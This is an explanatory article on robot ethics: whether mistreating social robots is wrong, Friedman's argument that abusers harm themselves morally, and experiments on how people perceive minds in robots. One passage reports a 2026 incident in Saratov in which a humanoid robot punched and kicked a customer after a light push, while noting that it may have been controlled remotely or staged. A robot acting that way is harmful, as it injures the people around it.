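# Mistreating social robots and the moral harm to the people who do it

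## Moral agents, moral patients and social robots

Robot ethics is the branch of applied philosophy that studies how people should build, use and treat robots, including whether it is wrong to hit, kick or insult social robots. These are physical robots built to interact with people through human or animal social cues. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, report that most authors on the subject doubt that current robots have sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, or any similar property that would matter morally. Some philosophers still think mistreating a robot can be wrong, and a few, including Cindy Friedman (2020), hold that the harm falls on the person who does it.

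In a simple case, a man alone at home repeatedly kicks his own humanoid robot. At each kick, the robot recoils and its speaker plays a cry of pain. The robot has no feelings, he damages nobody else's property, and nobody else ever finds out. Who, if anyone, does he wrong? If he wrongs nobody, has he still done something wrong?

### Agents, patients and sentience

A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong, or whose interests count when others decide how to act. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Nyholm and colleagues quote, describes a moral situation as having at least these two parts, an agent who initiates the action and a patient who receives it. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. A dog is also a patient and not an agent, because its owner can treat it cruelly but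 nobody seriously blames it for chewing a shoe. The man in the example is plainly an agent, but it is unclear whether the robot he kicks is a patient.

A moral patient is an entity with moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having this status if and only if it counts morally in its own right, however little. The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* requires that moral agents have obligations about how they treat the entity, and that they have those obligations for the entity's sake. The chapter adds that only a being with interests, meaning a stake in how things go, can meet the second condition. A car has no interests, because it makes no difference to the car whether it runs well or badly.

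The chapter argues that only sentient beings have interests. It defines a sentient being as one that has at least some pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which may be sensations such as pain or nausea, emotions such as fear, or moods such as irritability. A creature that could feel only pain would qualify. Consciousness is broader, because a being is conscious if it has any experience at all, whether or not the experience feels good or bad. A creature that saw colours and heard tones but was indifferent to all of them would be conscious without being sentient. Writers on robots often use the two words interchangeably, usually because they want to know whether the machine has any inner life.

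The chapter lists three kinds of evidence that an animal is sentient: behaviour, the nervous system, and the function that a mental state could have served in evolution. Fish, for example, show pain behaviour when researchers apply a noxious chemical to their lips, and show less of it after a dose of morphine. The robot's cry is at most behavioural evidence, and it is poor evidence because an engineer chose the sound and what triggers it. The robot has no nervous system, and no ancestors that survived because pain made them avoid injury. It is therefore reasonable to assume, as in the example, that this robot is not sentient, though this does not prove that no machine could ever be.

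Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption settles the robot's status. On the properties view, a being has moral status because of an intrinsic property, such as sentience. If the man's robot lacks the relevant property, it is not a moral patient, however anyone responds to it.

Nyholm and colleagues associate the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel with the relational view that moral status arises from how beings relate and respond to one another. On this view, a robot that people treat with moral consideration and welcome into their community could have some moral status even if no one has first established what goes on inside it.

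Both camps can accept the weaker claim that a social robot is a perceived moral patient, meaning that people respond to it as if it could be wronged, whether or not it can.

### Duties about a thing and duties to it

People have duties about many things to which they owe nothing. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a person with a painting. One may have a duty not to damage either unnecessarily, but the duty about the painting holds only for the sake of the people who care about it, while the duty about the person also holds for that person's own sake. *Moral Status* makes the same point about someone who wantonly destroys a painting or a working car. She may well act wrongly, but she wrongs the people with a legitimate claim on the object rather than the object itself.

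A directed duty is one that an agent owes to a particular being for that being's own sake. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* attributes this idea to rights-based theories of ethics, which it contrasts with consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. On a consequentialist theory such as Peter Singer's, agents have an undirected duty to consider the interests of every sentient being when they work out what morality requires. The difference between directed and undirected duties matters a good deal for animals and people. It has little effect for a robot that feels nothing, at least on the properties view, because such a robot has no interests to consider and cannot be owed anything.

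That still leaves indirect duties, which concern how we treat a thing but which we owe to someone else or to ourselves. The most familiar example involving robots is a duty to the owner. Nyholm and colleagues cite the philosopher Vincent Müller, who holds that a person who "mistreats" a social robot may wrong an owner who has grown attached to it, but cannot wrong the robot itself, any more than one can wrong a pencil or a toaster. A duty to the owner cannot explain why kicking the robot would be wrong in the private case, because the man kicking it is the owner.

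*Moral Status* contains a very similar example about an animal. Someone beats a bird to death. The bird has no owner or caretaker, so the beating damages nobody's property, and no other person will ever learn of it, so it offends nobody's feelings. It still seems clearly wrong. The chapter concludes that the only adequate explanation is that the bird itself has moral status, because it has an experiential well-being that the beating destroys.

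If we apply the same elimination to the robot, removing the owner and the audience leaves no experiential well-being to explain why kicking it would be wrong. One could conclude that the man does nothing wrong and any unease about him is a mistake, that he acts badly without wronging anybody, or that he wrongs someone the elimination passed over. The chapter rejects explanations based on property and other people's sensibilities, but not those based on what the beating does to the person who carries it out, or how that person might treat others later on. This gap hardly matters for the bird, whose own suffering is explanation enough, but for the robot these are the main explanations left.

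The feeling that kicking a robot is wrong does not establish that the robot has moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against inferences of this kind. It may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's child, even though the two children have the same moral status, because the parent has an additional obligation that comes from the relationship. The entry also discusses proposals to treat some beings as if they had a status they lack, to prevent harm to others. Such proposals may give good reasons to treat a being gently, but they do not give it that status, because the reasons are for the sake of someone else. A rule against kicking lifelike robots could be justified in this way without any belief about the inner life of robots.

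### Which robots are at issue

Nyholm and colleagues note that many researchers hesitate to define "robot" at all, since common definitions also seem to cover smartphones. Those who do define it usually describe an embodied machine that detects its surroundings through sensors and responds through actuators, the parts that move it, to carry out a task. A robot vacuum cleaner and a welding arm in a car factory both meet this description, but neither is a social robot. People can damage a factory arm or even swear at it, but its makers did not design it to greet anyone or react to touch.

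Social robots need not look human to do such things. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to handling in a way that some people find soothing. Sony's AIBO, another companion robot, is a dog that wags its tail, and some owners in Japan held funerals for older models that the company had stopped supporting. Humanoid robots copy the human body. NAO and Pepper do so in a simplified form, while Erica very realistically resembles a young woman. Chatbots and voice assistants also hold conversations, and people respond to them socially, but they have no bodies for people to physically mistreat.

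The philosophical argument applies best to a narrower group, sentient-like robots, which look and behave as if they were sentient. The man's robot belongs to this group because it recoils and cries out. A humanoid of the same shape that only regained its balance after each kick would be a less clear example.

### Robot abuse and some recorded incidents

In a 2015 study of children in a Japanese shopping complex, Dražen Brščić and colleagues defined robot abuse as "persistent offensive action, either verbal or non-verbal, or physical violence" that goes against the robot's role or its likeness to a person or an animal. This widely used definition mentions neither pain nor financial loss, so insults can count as abuse, while a technician who takes a robot apart for repair presumably does not commit any. Kicking a robot in private also qualifies. The definition leaves open whether abuse in this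 sense is morally wrong. A later paper from the same line of research, *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, describes the behaviour more concretely, as persistently blocking a robot's path, pushing or pulling it, or using abusive language.

The robot in the 2015 study was a Robovie 2, which the researchers operated remotely in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and turned back if they did not. Children deliberately blocked it, particularly when in groups and unsupervised, and some went on to insult, kick or punch it. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* draws on 40 hours of data that include 363 children who physically abused a robot, and reports that physical abuse by one child was associated with physical abuse by another.

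Adults were responsible for the better-known incidents. In most of these, unlike the private case, the robot belonged to somebody else and there were witnesses or a camera.

In February 2015 the American robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which employees kick its four-legged robot Spot from the side, and the robot staggers and recovers its footing. The kicks were meant to demonstrate the robot's balance, but some viewers said they found them upsetting. The kicks were probably not abuse by Brščić and colleagues' definition, since being shoved in a demonstration was arguably part of the robot's role.

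The destruction of hitchBOT in the summer of the same year is a much clearer example. Canadian researchers had built this talking robot to hitchhike, so it depended entirely on strangers for transport. It had already crossed Canada. About two weeks into a journey across the United States, attackers in Philadelphia stripped it, dismembered it and removed its head.

Some attacks on robots mainly target the organisation behind the machine. In December 2017 an animal welfare society in San Francisco withdrew a Knightscope security robot from the streets around its premises. Homeless people nearby had accused the robot of harassing them, and someone had reportedly thrown a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. This looks more like a protest against the organisation than cruelty to something lifelike.

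On 16 September 2025, the streamer Darren Jason Watkins Jr., known online as IShowSpeed, met Rizzbot, a humanoid that entertains crowds in Austin, Texas, with jokes and teasing. FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* reports that the livestream, which drew more than 780,000 views, shows Rizzbot teasing Watkins and Watkins punching it less than two minutes in. According to Joel Levine, the lawyer for the robot's maker, Watkins also put it in a headlock and pinned it down while it tried to right itself. The police confirmed that they were called to the scene. Talk Radio 960 reported that the company, Social Robotics, sued in Travis County for $1 million. Levine said the company lost both the robot, which he described as a total loss, and business, including an appearance with the YouTube creator MrBeast.

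In early September 2026, footage spread from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), reports that a customer offered a humanoid robot his hand, got no response and gave it a light, joking push. Seconds later the robot began throwing martial-arts punches and kicks, and two employees struggled to stop it. One playful push is a marginal example of abuse, and the robot's reaction may not have been spontaneous. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) reports that some viewers thought the robot was defending itself, while others asked whether someone was controlling it remotely. The shop had published the video itself, which led to speculation that it had staged the scene for publicity.

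## The argument that people are the moral patients of their own acts toward robots

If a man kicks his own robot in private and the robot feels nothing, the kick could harm only the man himself. In *Human-robot moral relations*, Friedman (2020) argues that people who treat social robots immorally may suffer moral harm from doing so. They would then be both the moral agents and the "actual moral patients" of their acts, while the robots are only perceived moral patients.

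Friedman's aim is partly practical, because she thinks debates about whether a robot could be conscious or a moral patient often slow down discussion of how people should treat robots now. If the harm falls on the human, ethicists can discuss it before anyone settles those debates. Friedman's *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (2020), a master's dissertation from the University of Pretoria, takes the same human-centred approach to sex robots. She argues that no technology is good or bad in itself, and that ethicists should look at how people interact with the robots rather than what they use them for.

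### Three relations between people and robots

Friedman describes three relations in which a person may be a moral patient when dealing with social robots. The examples given here are reconstructions.

One person can act on another through a robot. If an intruder takes control of a neighbour's companion robot over the internet and threatens her through its speaker, the intruder is the agent, the neighbour is the patient, and the robot carries the threat much as a telephone would. People can also act on someone by damaging a robot, as when a man smashes his sister's AIBO to hurt her.

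A person can also be the patient of something a robot does. Nyholm and colleagues adapt a case from Yorick Wilks in which a care robot gives an elderly woman the wrong advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When someone complains on her behalf, the company points to small print in which it denies all blame. The woman is the patient of the robot's advice whether or not the robot can be a moral agent. Nyholm and colleagues think such cases may require us either to extend the idea of moral responsibility to artificial agents or to keep robots out of some roles.

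Friedman's paper is mainly about cases in which one person is both the agent and the patient of an act toward a robot, as when the man kicks his robot. A patient in this sense can be active, as the man is. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Nyholm and colleagues cite, uses the word to mean someone passive. He worries that people with robot companions may go out into the world less, exercise their agency less, and become mere patients who receive whatever benefits the machines provide.

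### The argument step by step

Friedman gives the starting points and the conclusion. The steps marked "reconstruction" fill the gaps between them.

1. Some social robots seem conscious to the people who interact with them. (Friedman; empirical)
2. Someone who mistreats such a robot does something that would wrong it if it were as it seems. (reconstruction; conceptual)
3. Treating a robot in this way may morally harm the person who does it. (Friedman; empirical, given a definition of moral harm)
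4. The person chooses the act and can answer for it, and so is its moral agent. (reconstruction; conceptual)
5. If an act morally harms a person, that person is a moral patient of the act. (reconstruction; conceptual)
6. The robot only seems to be a moral patient. (Friedman; partly empirical and partly conceptual)
7. So the person is both the agent and the actual patient of the act, and the robot is only a perceived patient. (Friedman's conclusion)

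The argument depends on robots seeming conscious, so it applies only to certain people and certain robots. The Boston Dynamics employees who kicked Spot presumably thought they were testing its balance, not hurting a victim. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that the kicks did them any moral harm. There is evidence that people respond to robots roughly as the argument requires. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, analysed 1,395 stories by 465 respondents about how people might treat social robots morally or immorally. Such stories can show that people think a robot can be treated badly, which is close to seeing it as conscious but not quite the same.

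Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, argues that today's robots are not real moral patients because they feel nothing when people treat them well or badly. This argument that the robot only seems to be a patient relies on an empirical claim, that robots feel nothing, and a conceptual one, that a being must feel something to be a real patient. Supporters of the properties view based on sentience accept the conceptual claim, but supporters of the relational view do not.

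There is also a gap between the third step and the conclusion. Friedman speaks of the "possibility" that mistreating a robot morally harms the person, but she concludes that the person is an actual patient. If only those whom an act harms are its patients, a man who kicks his robot once and is not harmed by it is not a patient. The conclusion could still follow if a patient is anyone whose interests are at stake. Pedestrians have a claim on a drunk driver's attention even on nights when he hits nobody, because he puts them at risk. The man's character could likewise be at risk in every kick, including those that do not harm it. The fifth step would then have to cover the risk of moral harm as well as the harm itself.

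### What moral harm has to mean

Moral harm is damage to a person's character or capacity to act well. This definition is also a reconstruction, but the argument would not work with a much looser one. Suppose the man bruises his foot, pays for a repair and lies awake feeling guilty. These things are bad for him without being moral harms. The guilt may be a good sign, because it suggests that apparent suffering still troubles him. Moral harm would be more plausible if the robot's cry made him hesitate in January and he no longer noticed it in June.

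Moral harm must also be more than having acted immorally. Friedman writes that the "immoral treatment" of robots may morally harm people. If the treatment is immoral only because of the harm, and the harm is only having done something immoral, the argument is circular. The second step avoids this by describing the treatment as what would wrong the robot if the robot were as it seems, without calling it immoral. One can then ask separately whether people who treat robots this way become more callous or less patient.

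The BMJ blog post *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (2020) suggests two ways that mistreating robots might harm the people who do it. They might harden themselves to human suffering by practising on imitation humans, or strengthen their darker desires by indulging them. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman adds a slower process that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People learn moral skills through repeated practice, and a skill they rarely use may never develop. Friedman's example is patience, which people learn by putting up with each other's faults. A robot that meets its owner's every need gives the owner no practice at this.

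Deskilling is a moral harm, but it has little to do with abuse. The owner of an obliging robot could become less patient with people while always being polite to the machine. The 2020 argument therefore depends on mistreatment hardening people or strengthening their cruel desires.

It is harder to show that a worse character is bad for the person who has it. A contented bully may have plenty of friends, sleep well and never regret anything. If how well a life goes depends only on how it feels, becoming a bully has not harmed him, although it may well have harmed others. Friedman needs a theory on which being a worse person is itself a loss to that person. Such theories go back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Socrates argues that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it.

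Friedman's later article, *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022), draws on ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises interdependent relationships. As Nyholm and colleagues summarise it, ubuntu holds that a person is biologically human from the start but becomes "fully human" only by growing into a better, more moral version of themselves. People do this through relationships that involve traits such as reciprocity and solidarity, which a relationship with a robot cannot fully involve. In the article, Friedman worries that robots will crowd out human company, not that people will abuse them. But if becoming fully human is part of a good life, anything that makes a person crueller makes that person's own life worse, even if they feel contented.

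### Whether being affected by one's own act is enough

If being affected by one's own act makes a person its moral patient, then a man who breaks his hand punching a wall is both agent and patient. So is someone who practises the piano or eats too much lunch. The double role would then be trivial, because nearly everything people do affects them in some way. Friedman describes the relation between humans and social robots as "unique", but it could hardly be unique if so many ordinary acts involved the same double role.

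Floridi's definition of the patient as the receiver of the action does not help Friedman much, because the robot receives the kick and the man who kicks it receives only a further effect. She therefore needs an account of which effects on an agent make the agent a patient.

Her best reply is to add two conditions. The effect must be moral harm, which rules out the broken hand, and the act must be aimed at something that seems able to suffer, which rules out the wall. The second condition also identifies a particular way in which character could deteriorate. To keep kicking something that cries out, a person usually has to override or lose the response that would make him stop, and a wall prompts no such response. The table shows how the conditions apply to some simple cases.

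| Act | Does the target seem able to suffer? | Can it suffer? | Patients of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man punches a wall | No | No | None |
| A man kicks a sentient-like robot | Yes | No | The man, if the kick harms him morally |
| A man kicks a dog | Yes | Yes | The dog, and the man too if the kick harms him morally |
| A man kicks a box, not knowing there is a cat inside | No | Yes | The cat |

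With these conditions, the double role of agent and patient is no longer trivial, but it is less special than Friedman suggests. The man who kicks the dog has both roles too, and his case differs only in that the dog is also a patient. When someone mistreats a robot, the agent is the only actual patient. The same is true when a player tortures a convincing video game character, which also seems to suffer but does not. Robots may differ from game characters in degree, since Friedman reports in *Artefacts of Change* that a body and physical movement strengthen people's tendency to see a machine as a social actor.

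A man who punches walls every evening could also become more violent. On the revised account, he suffers moral harm without being the patient of his punches, which seems a little arbitrary. Friedman could drop the second condition and count him as a patient, but she would then have to give up the claim that acts toward robots are distinctive.

None of this yet makes it wrong to kick the robot. People do many things that are bad for them, such as neglecting a language they once spoke well, and we usually call this unwise rather than immoral. The man might also say that he accepts the risk to his character, as he would the risk of a dangerous sport. Being the patient of his own act gives him a reason to stop, but that reason amounts to an obligation only if he owes something to himself, and philosophers disagree about whether duties to oneself exist.

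### Whether the real victims are other people

Most people who mistreat robots also spend time with other people. The BMJ post gives "heightened risk" as a reason not to maltreat humanlike robots, meaning that people who do so would be more likely to treat humans similarly. Perhaps this risk is our real worry about the man and his robot. If so, the patients who matter are his later victims, and his double role looks like an indirect version of the conduit relation, in which one person's act reaches another through a robot.

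Friedman's later work partly supports this objection. In *Artefacts of Change*, she discusses the immoral treatment of robots under the heading of relations between humans. She cites Robert Sparrow for the view that such treatment damages our moral character, and Anne Gerdes and Kate Darling for the view that it may affect how we treat other people. She presents both as ways robots could change human relationships.

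A good reply to this objection begins by distinguishing one act from several. When a man smashes his sister's AIBO to hurt her, a single act harms her through the robot. Suppose another man kicks his robot every day for a year and then begins to hit his brother. The brother is the patient of the blows, but the robot plays no part in them, and the man is responsible for each blow as a separate choice. If the kicks contributed to the blows, they did so by changing the man. This account of later victims therefore depends on the moral harm that the objection treats as irrelevant.

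Mistreating robots could lead to later human victims even if it doesn't change the abuser's character. The BMJ post also describes a risk of mistaken identity, in which someone who thinks it permissible to harm robots attacks a human he takes for one. His attack could result from a false belief about what is in front of him, without any change in his character. This risk is remote for now, since Friedman notes in *Artefacts of Change* that nobody is close to building robots that people would mistake for humans. A more realistic case would be a child who sees another child hit a robot and then copies the behaviour on a classmate. The classmate is harmed through imitation, whether or not hitting the robot changed the first child's character.

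Suppose the year of kicking has made the man crueller, but he then moves to a remote island and never meets another person or animal. Anyone who thinks something bad has still happened accepts that he can be a patient of his own acts independently of anyone else. Others think that character matters only because it affects how people treat others, and for them Friedman's relation is at most a step towards harming someone else.

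Other philosophers also think the harm can affect more than one person. The book review *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism* contrasts Gerdes's warning that cruelty to robots may corrupt the agent's character with Nyholm's view that the harm extends to humanity more widely. *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025) allows that mistreating humanoids could harm humans directly in some cases and indirectly in others.

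The double role is therefore distinct from the conduit relation, but the objection is still partly right about how much the double role matters. If a man alone on an island becomes harsher, that is a minor misfortune compared with injury to a brother. Most of the case for discouraging robot abuse would have to come from carry-over to the treatment of people, and experiments are needed to show whether that happens.

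### Whether the argument avoids the question of robot consciousness

Friedman wants to avoid the debate about robot consciousness, but she takes a side in it when she claims in her conclusion that robots are only perceived moral patients. Anyone who thinks that a robot is conscious, or that moral status depends on relationships, will reject that claim.

Friedman could reply that only one of the argument's two claims needs a view about robots. The other, that the man may be a patient of his own act, rests on how the robot seems to him and what kicking it does to him, and both could be the same whether or not the robot feels anything. She could therefore say that he is an actual patient whether or not the robot is one too. If the robot turned out to be sentient, that would add a second reason not to kick it without removing the first.

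This reply works as long as all the reasons support the same action, and sometimes they conflict. Suppose the manufacturer finds that owners become callous because they get used to the robot's cries, and sends out an update that silences them. The robot no longer seems to suffer when kicked, so its owners have nothing to harden themselves against. If the robot feels nothing, the update solves the problem, but if it does feel pain, the update hides that pain and makes the kicking more likely to continue. Nobody could tell whether the update was an improvement without a view about whether the robot feels anything.

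The same difficulty would arise if experiments showed that hitting a robot made some people gentler toward their families. Someone who considered only the effects on humans would then recommend hitting the robot. That recommendation would be harder to justify if there were a serious chance that the robot was sentient.

So Friedman can avoid the question when she argues that we have a reason to treat today's lifelike robots gently, but not when the interests of humans and robots might conflict, or when she says that the person is the only actual patient. Postponing the question matters very little for the simple robot in the example, which is almost certainly not sentient. It would matter more if engineers built robots with a better claim to sentience. Nyholm and colleagues name researchers, including Minoru Asada and Thomas Metzinger, who take the possibility of conscious robots seriously.

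### Friedman's later work on humanoids

Since 2020, Friedman has shifted her focus from social robots in general to humanoids, and from mistreatment to the wider effects of living with them. Her doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (Friedman, 2025), collects papers about what happens when people relate to humanoids as if they were human. She asks how this affects the people themselves and their interactions with the robots, and how the answers could guide decisions about building and using humanoids. She has also argued for giving humanoids negative rights, such as freedom from violence, for the sake of people.

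Her focus on humanoids rests on a claim about how people perceive them. In *Artefacts of Change* she accepts that people also bond with robots such as the seal Paro, but she cites research that people respond in a more realistically human way when a robot both looks and behaves like a human. They do so while "acutely aware" that they are dealing with an artefact. This matters for the 2020 argument because it means the robot can seem conscious to someone who knows it is an artefact.

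The article draws on post-phenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how technologies shape people's experience of the world. Glasses, for instance, become part of how their wearer sees. Friedman argues that humanoids could change how people relate to technology, to one another and to themselves. People have traditionally seen technology as a mere tool, and a humanoid that they feel obliged to treat well challenges that view. Relationships between people could suffer if someone got used to a robot partner that never leaves and never disagrees.

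Friedman uses "human-self relations" to mean people's understanding of what it is to be human, not the double role from 2020. She expects humanoids to unsettle this understanding in two ways. People have long looked for a feature that sets humans apart, such as reason, feeling or political life, and they may look for another each time a machine appears to share one. Sophia, a talking humanoid from the company Hanson Robotics, received honorary Saudi citizenship and has appeared at a United Nations meeting. Few people would conclude that Sophia is a political animal in Aristotle's sense, but it takes some thought to explain why not.

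People might also begin to think of themselves as machines. Friedman calls this "robotomorphy", a term she takes from Henrik Skaug Sætra, and it is the reverse of the usual tendency to see human traits in robots. She compares it with how scientists who studied rats to learn about human nature applied their findings to humans, which some critics complained gave a warped picture of people. If seeing people as machines led someone to underestimate how much others feel, it would be a form of dehumanisation.

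Neither change requires anyone to mistreat a robot. A woman who treats her humanoid kindly for twenty years might still come to think of her own mind as a mechanism, and it is not obvious that this would harm her. Friedman says that change is not necessarily bad and leaves a full moral assessment to later research. The 2020 argument, by contrast, begins with immoral treatment and concerns the harm it may do to the person responsible.

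## Why people perceive a mind in a robot they know to be a machine

Friedman's argument begins with robots that seem conscious, and she accepts that people can have this impression while knowing that the robot is an artefact. The two are compatible, just as a straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight.

Researchers often conflate three states that can occur separately. The man who kicks his robot might believe that it is conscious, and would say so if asked. He might feel as if it were conscious, and wince at its cry. Or he might judge that kicking it is wrong. An engineer who is certain that the robot feels nothing, and who sees nothing wrong with kicking it, may still wince. Her colleague may feel nothing and still condemn the kick as thuggish. Friedman's argument requires only the feeling, because perceived consciousness is an impression, not a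 belief. Evidence that people condemn robot abuse therefore does not by itself show that robots seem conscious to them.

### The cues a robot gives

Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things, takes very little to trigger. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute social motives even to simple geometric shapes moving around a screen.

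Movement can have the same effect in robots that nobody designed to be likeable. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, Sweeney (2021) describes Roomba owners who name their faceless vacuum cleaner, talk to it and feel distressed when it gets stuck in a corner. She also retells a 2007 Washington Post story about an American military test of an insect-like mine-clearing robot that lost a leg each time it set off a mine. The colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself forward on its last leg.

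A robot's shape and its displays of emotion also affect how people respond to it. Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* collects several of the older experiments. In two studies from 2007, Christoph Bartneck and collaborators found that people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. In 2009 Laurel Riek and colleagues showed people videos of robots being treated harshly, and viewers felt more empathy for the robots that looked more human. In 2015 Stela Seo and colleagues found evidence of increased empathy for a physically present humanoid that acted as if it feared losing its memory.

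Some cues come from what people are told about a robot rather than from how it looks or moves. In another study from 2015, Kate Darling and colleagues asked people to strike a small bug-shaped toy robot with a hammer. People hesitated more if they had first read a story about the robot's preferences and experiences.

### Attributing agency and experience

Psychologists call attributing mental states to something "mind perception". In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people think about minds along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear and pain. People usually credit robots with a moderate amount of agency and very little experience. A delivery robot that finds its way through a crowd may seem to have a plan but no feelings, and a robot without apparent feelings does not seem able to suffer.

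Harm can change how much experience people attribute to its victim. In a 2013 study by Adrian Ward and colleagues, participants who read about someone deliberately harming a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state or a dead person credited the victim with more mind than participants who read about no such harm. The researchers called this effect the harm-made mind.

The usual explanation is the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people understand every wrong as involving an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. When readers see someone acting with obvious malice, they therefore look for a sufferer. The robot is the only candidate, so they become more inclined to think that it can feel pain. Once they attribute pain to it, they attribute other mental capacities to it too.

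Newer experiments have confirmed parts of this account and cast doubt on others. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed each of 253 participants a computer-generated picture of a human or robotic face. The face was either burned on one side or undamaged, and a hand held out a taser or a flower towards it. Participants credited burned faces with a greater capacity for experience and for pain than undamaged ones. The robot's average pain rating on a seven-point scale was about 2 without the burn and about 2.6 with it. The object in the hand made no significant difference to either rating.

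This counts against the view that malice is what makes people perceive a mind in the robot. A defender of dyadic morality could reply that a kind act also has a patient, the one acted upon, so the flower might have fit the theory's template as well as the taser did. But the burn itself raised the ratings, and nothing in the picture indicated who had caused it. A visible injury may be enough to make a robot seem more capable of pain, whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

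Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated Ward's study in two online experiments with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about George, a complex social robot that either could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear or had no emotional abilities. They then read that a Dr Richardson often either re-oiled George's circuits or stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. They rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the average ratings.

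| | Dr Richardson stabs George | Dr Richardson oils George |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, emotional robot | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Experiment 1, unemotional robot | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, emotional robot | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 2, unemotional robot | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised the average in every row, but by little more than half a point at most. The description of George's emotions made a bigger difference. All the averages are well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole still denied that George could feel pain, though less firmly when someone stabbed the robot.

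Participants also rated 18 other capacities, such as feeling fear and making plans. Here the result was more surprising. Ward and colleagues had found that harm increased the overall amount of mind people saw in a robot, and Wieringa and colleagues found no significant change. They then divided the effect of harm into two parts. One part ran through pain: harm raised the pain ratings, and people who gave higher pain ratings also saw more mind. The other part was whatever difference remained between the stabbing and oiling groups after the researchers had allowed for the pain ratings. In points on the seven-point scale, the sums were:

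- Experiment 1: 0.13 through pain − 0.18 directly = −0.05 overall
- Experiment 2: 0.20 through pain − 0.21 directly = −0.01 overall

The two parts almost exactly cancelled each other out. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both anthropomorphise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it on purpose. They suggest that readers may deny the robot a mind to justify the harm, as many people do with the animals they eat. Readers may also have an automatic reaction that they correct on reflection, or they may deny the robot a mind because they find a machine with feelings eerie.

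The negative part may instead reflect differences between the participants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about the stabbing or the oiling, but they could not assign pain ratings, and some people see minds in machines more readily than others. Suppose two participants both give George a 3 for pain. One read about the oiling and gave a 3 because she readily sees minds in machines, while the other read about the stabbing and would otherwise have given a 2. The first will probably rate George's other capacities higher too. Comparing people with equal pain ratings could therefore make harm appear to reduce perceived mind even if it led nobody to deny George any mental capacity. The rise in pain ratings does not have this problem, so it is the safer finding.

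In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) used stories rather than ratings to study how people imagine humans treating a robot. She showed each of 442 people in the United States a video of a humanoid, a six-legged robot or a one-eyed stationary machine. All three robots introduced themselves as Ray in the same voice. Participants then wrote short stories in which a human treated Ray well or badly, for example with care, harm, loyalty or betrayal. The stories about harm mostly involved physical attacks, with 131 mentions. There were also 54 mentions of verbal attacks, such as calling Ray a can opener or a microwave, and 51 of the human treating Ray as a mere object.

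Banks defines a perceived moral patient as an entity that the observer understands to be capable of benefiting or suffering from what others do. Her definition therefore requires some belief about the entity, which Friedman's account does not. The participants' stories don't establish that they held this belief, because the instructions had already asked them to imagine a human disregarding Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being", and people can write about suffering they don't believe is real.

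### Anger, guilt and discomfort

The best-known demonstration that people feel for robots is a workshop that Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva in 2013. Groups played with Pleos, robotic baby dinosaurs about the size of a small cat. The organisers then asked them to tie up, strike and "kill" the robots. In Darling's account, which Sweeney quotes, many people refused to hurt the Pleos, and some physically shielded them from others in their group. One woman took out her robot's battery and later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to "spare it the pain". Everyone knew that the organisers had bought the robots to destroy them, but the groups gave up only one, and most participants giggled nervously as it whimpered.

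Flattery describes such a workshop as one in which every participant refused to destroy a Pleo, but omits the one that the groups eventually sacrificed. The workshop also had no comparison group asked to smash an equally expensive toy that did not whimper, and Sweeney points out that the word "kill" may have encouraged people to think of the Pleos as alive. She adds that people often dislike seeing anything destroyed, even the windows of a house due for demolition. That could explain some of the refusals, but not the removal of the battery, which did nothing to protect the toy from damage and made sense only as a way to spare the dinosaur suffering.

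Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, measured such feelings under more controlled conditions. They randomly assigned 201 participants to watch one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In the first, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Participants reported their anger and guilt, and software analysed webcam video of their faces for brief expressions of anger.

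| Average | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
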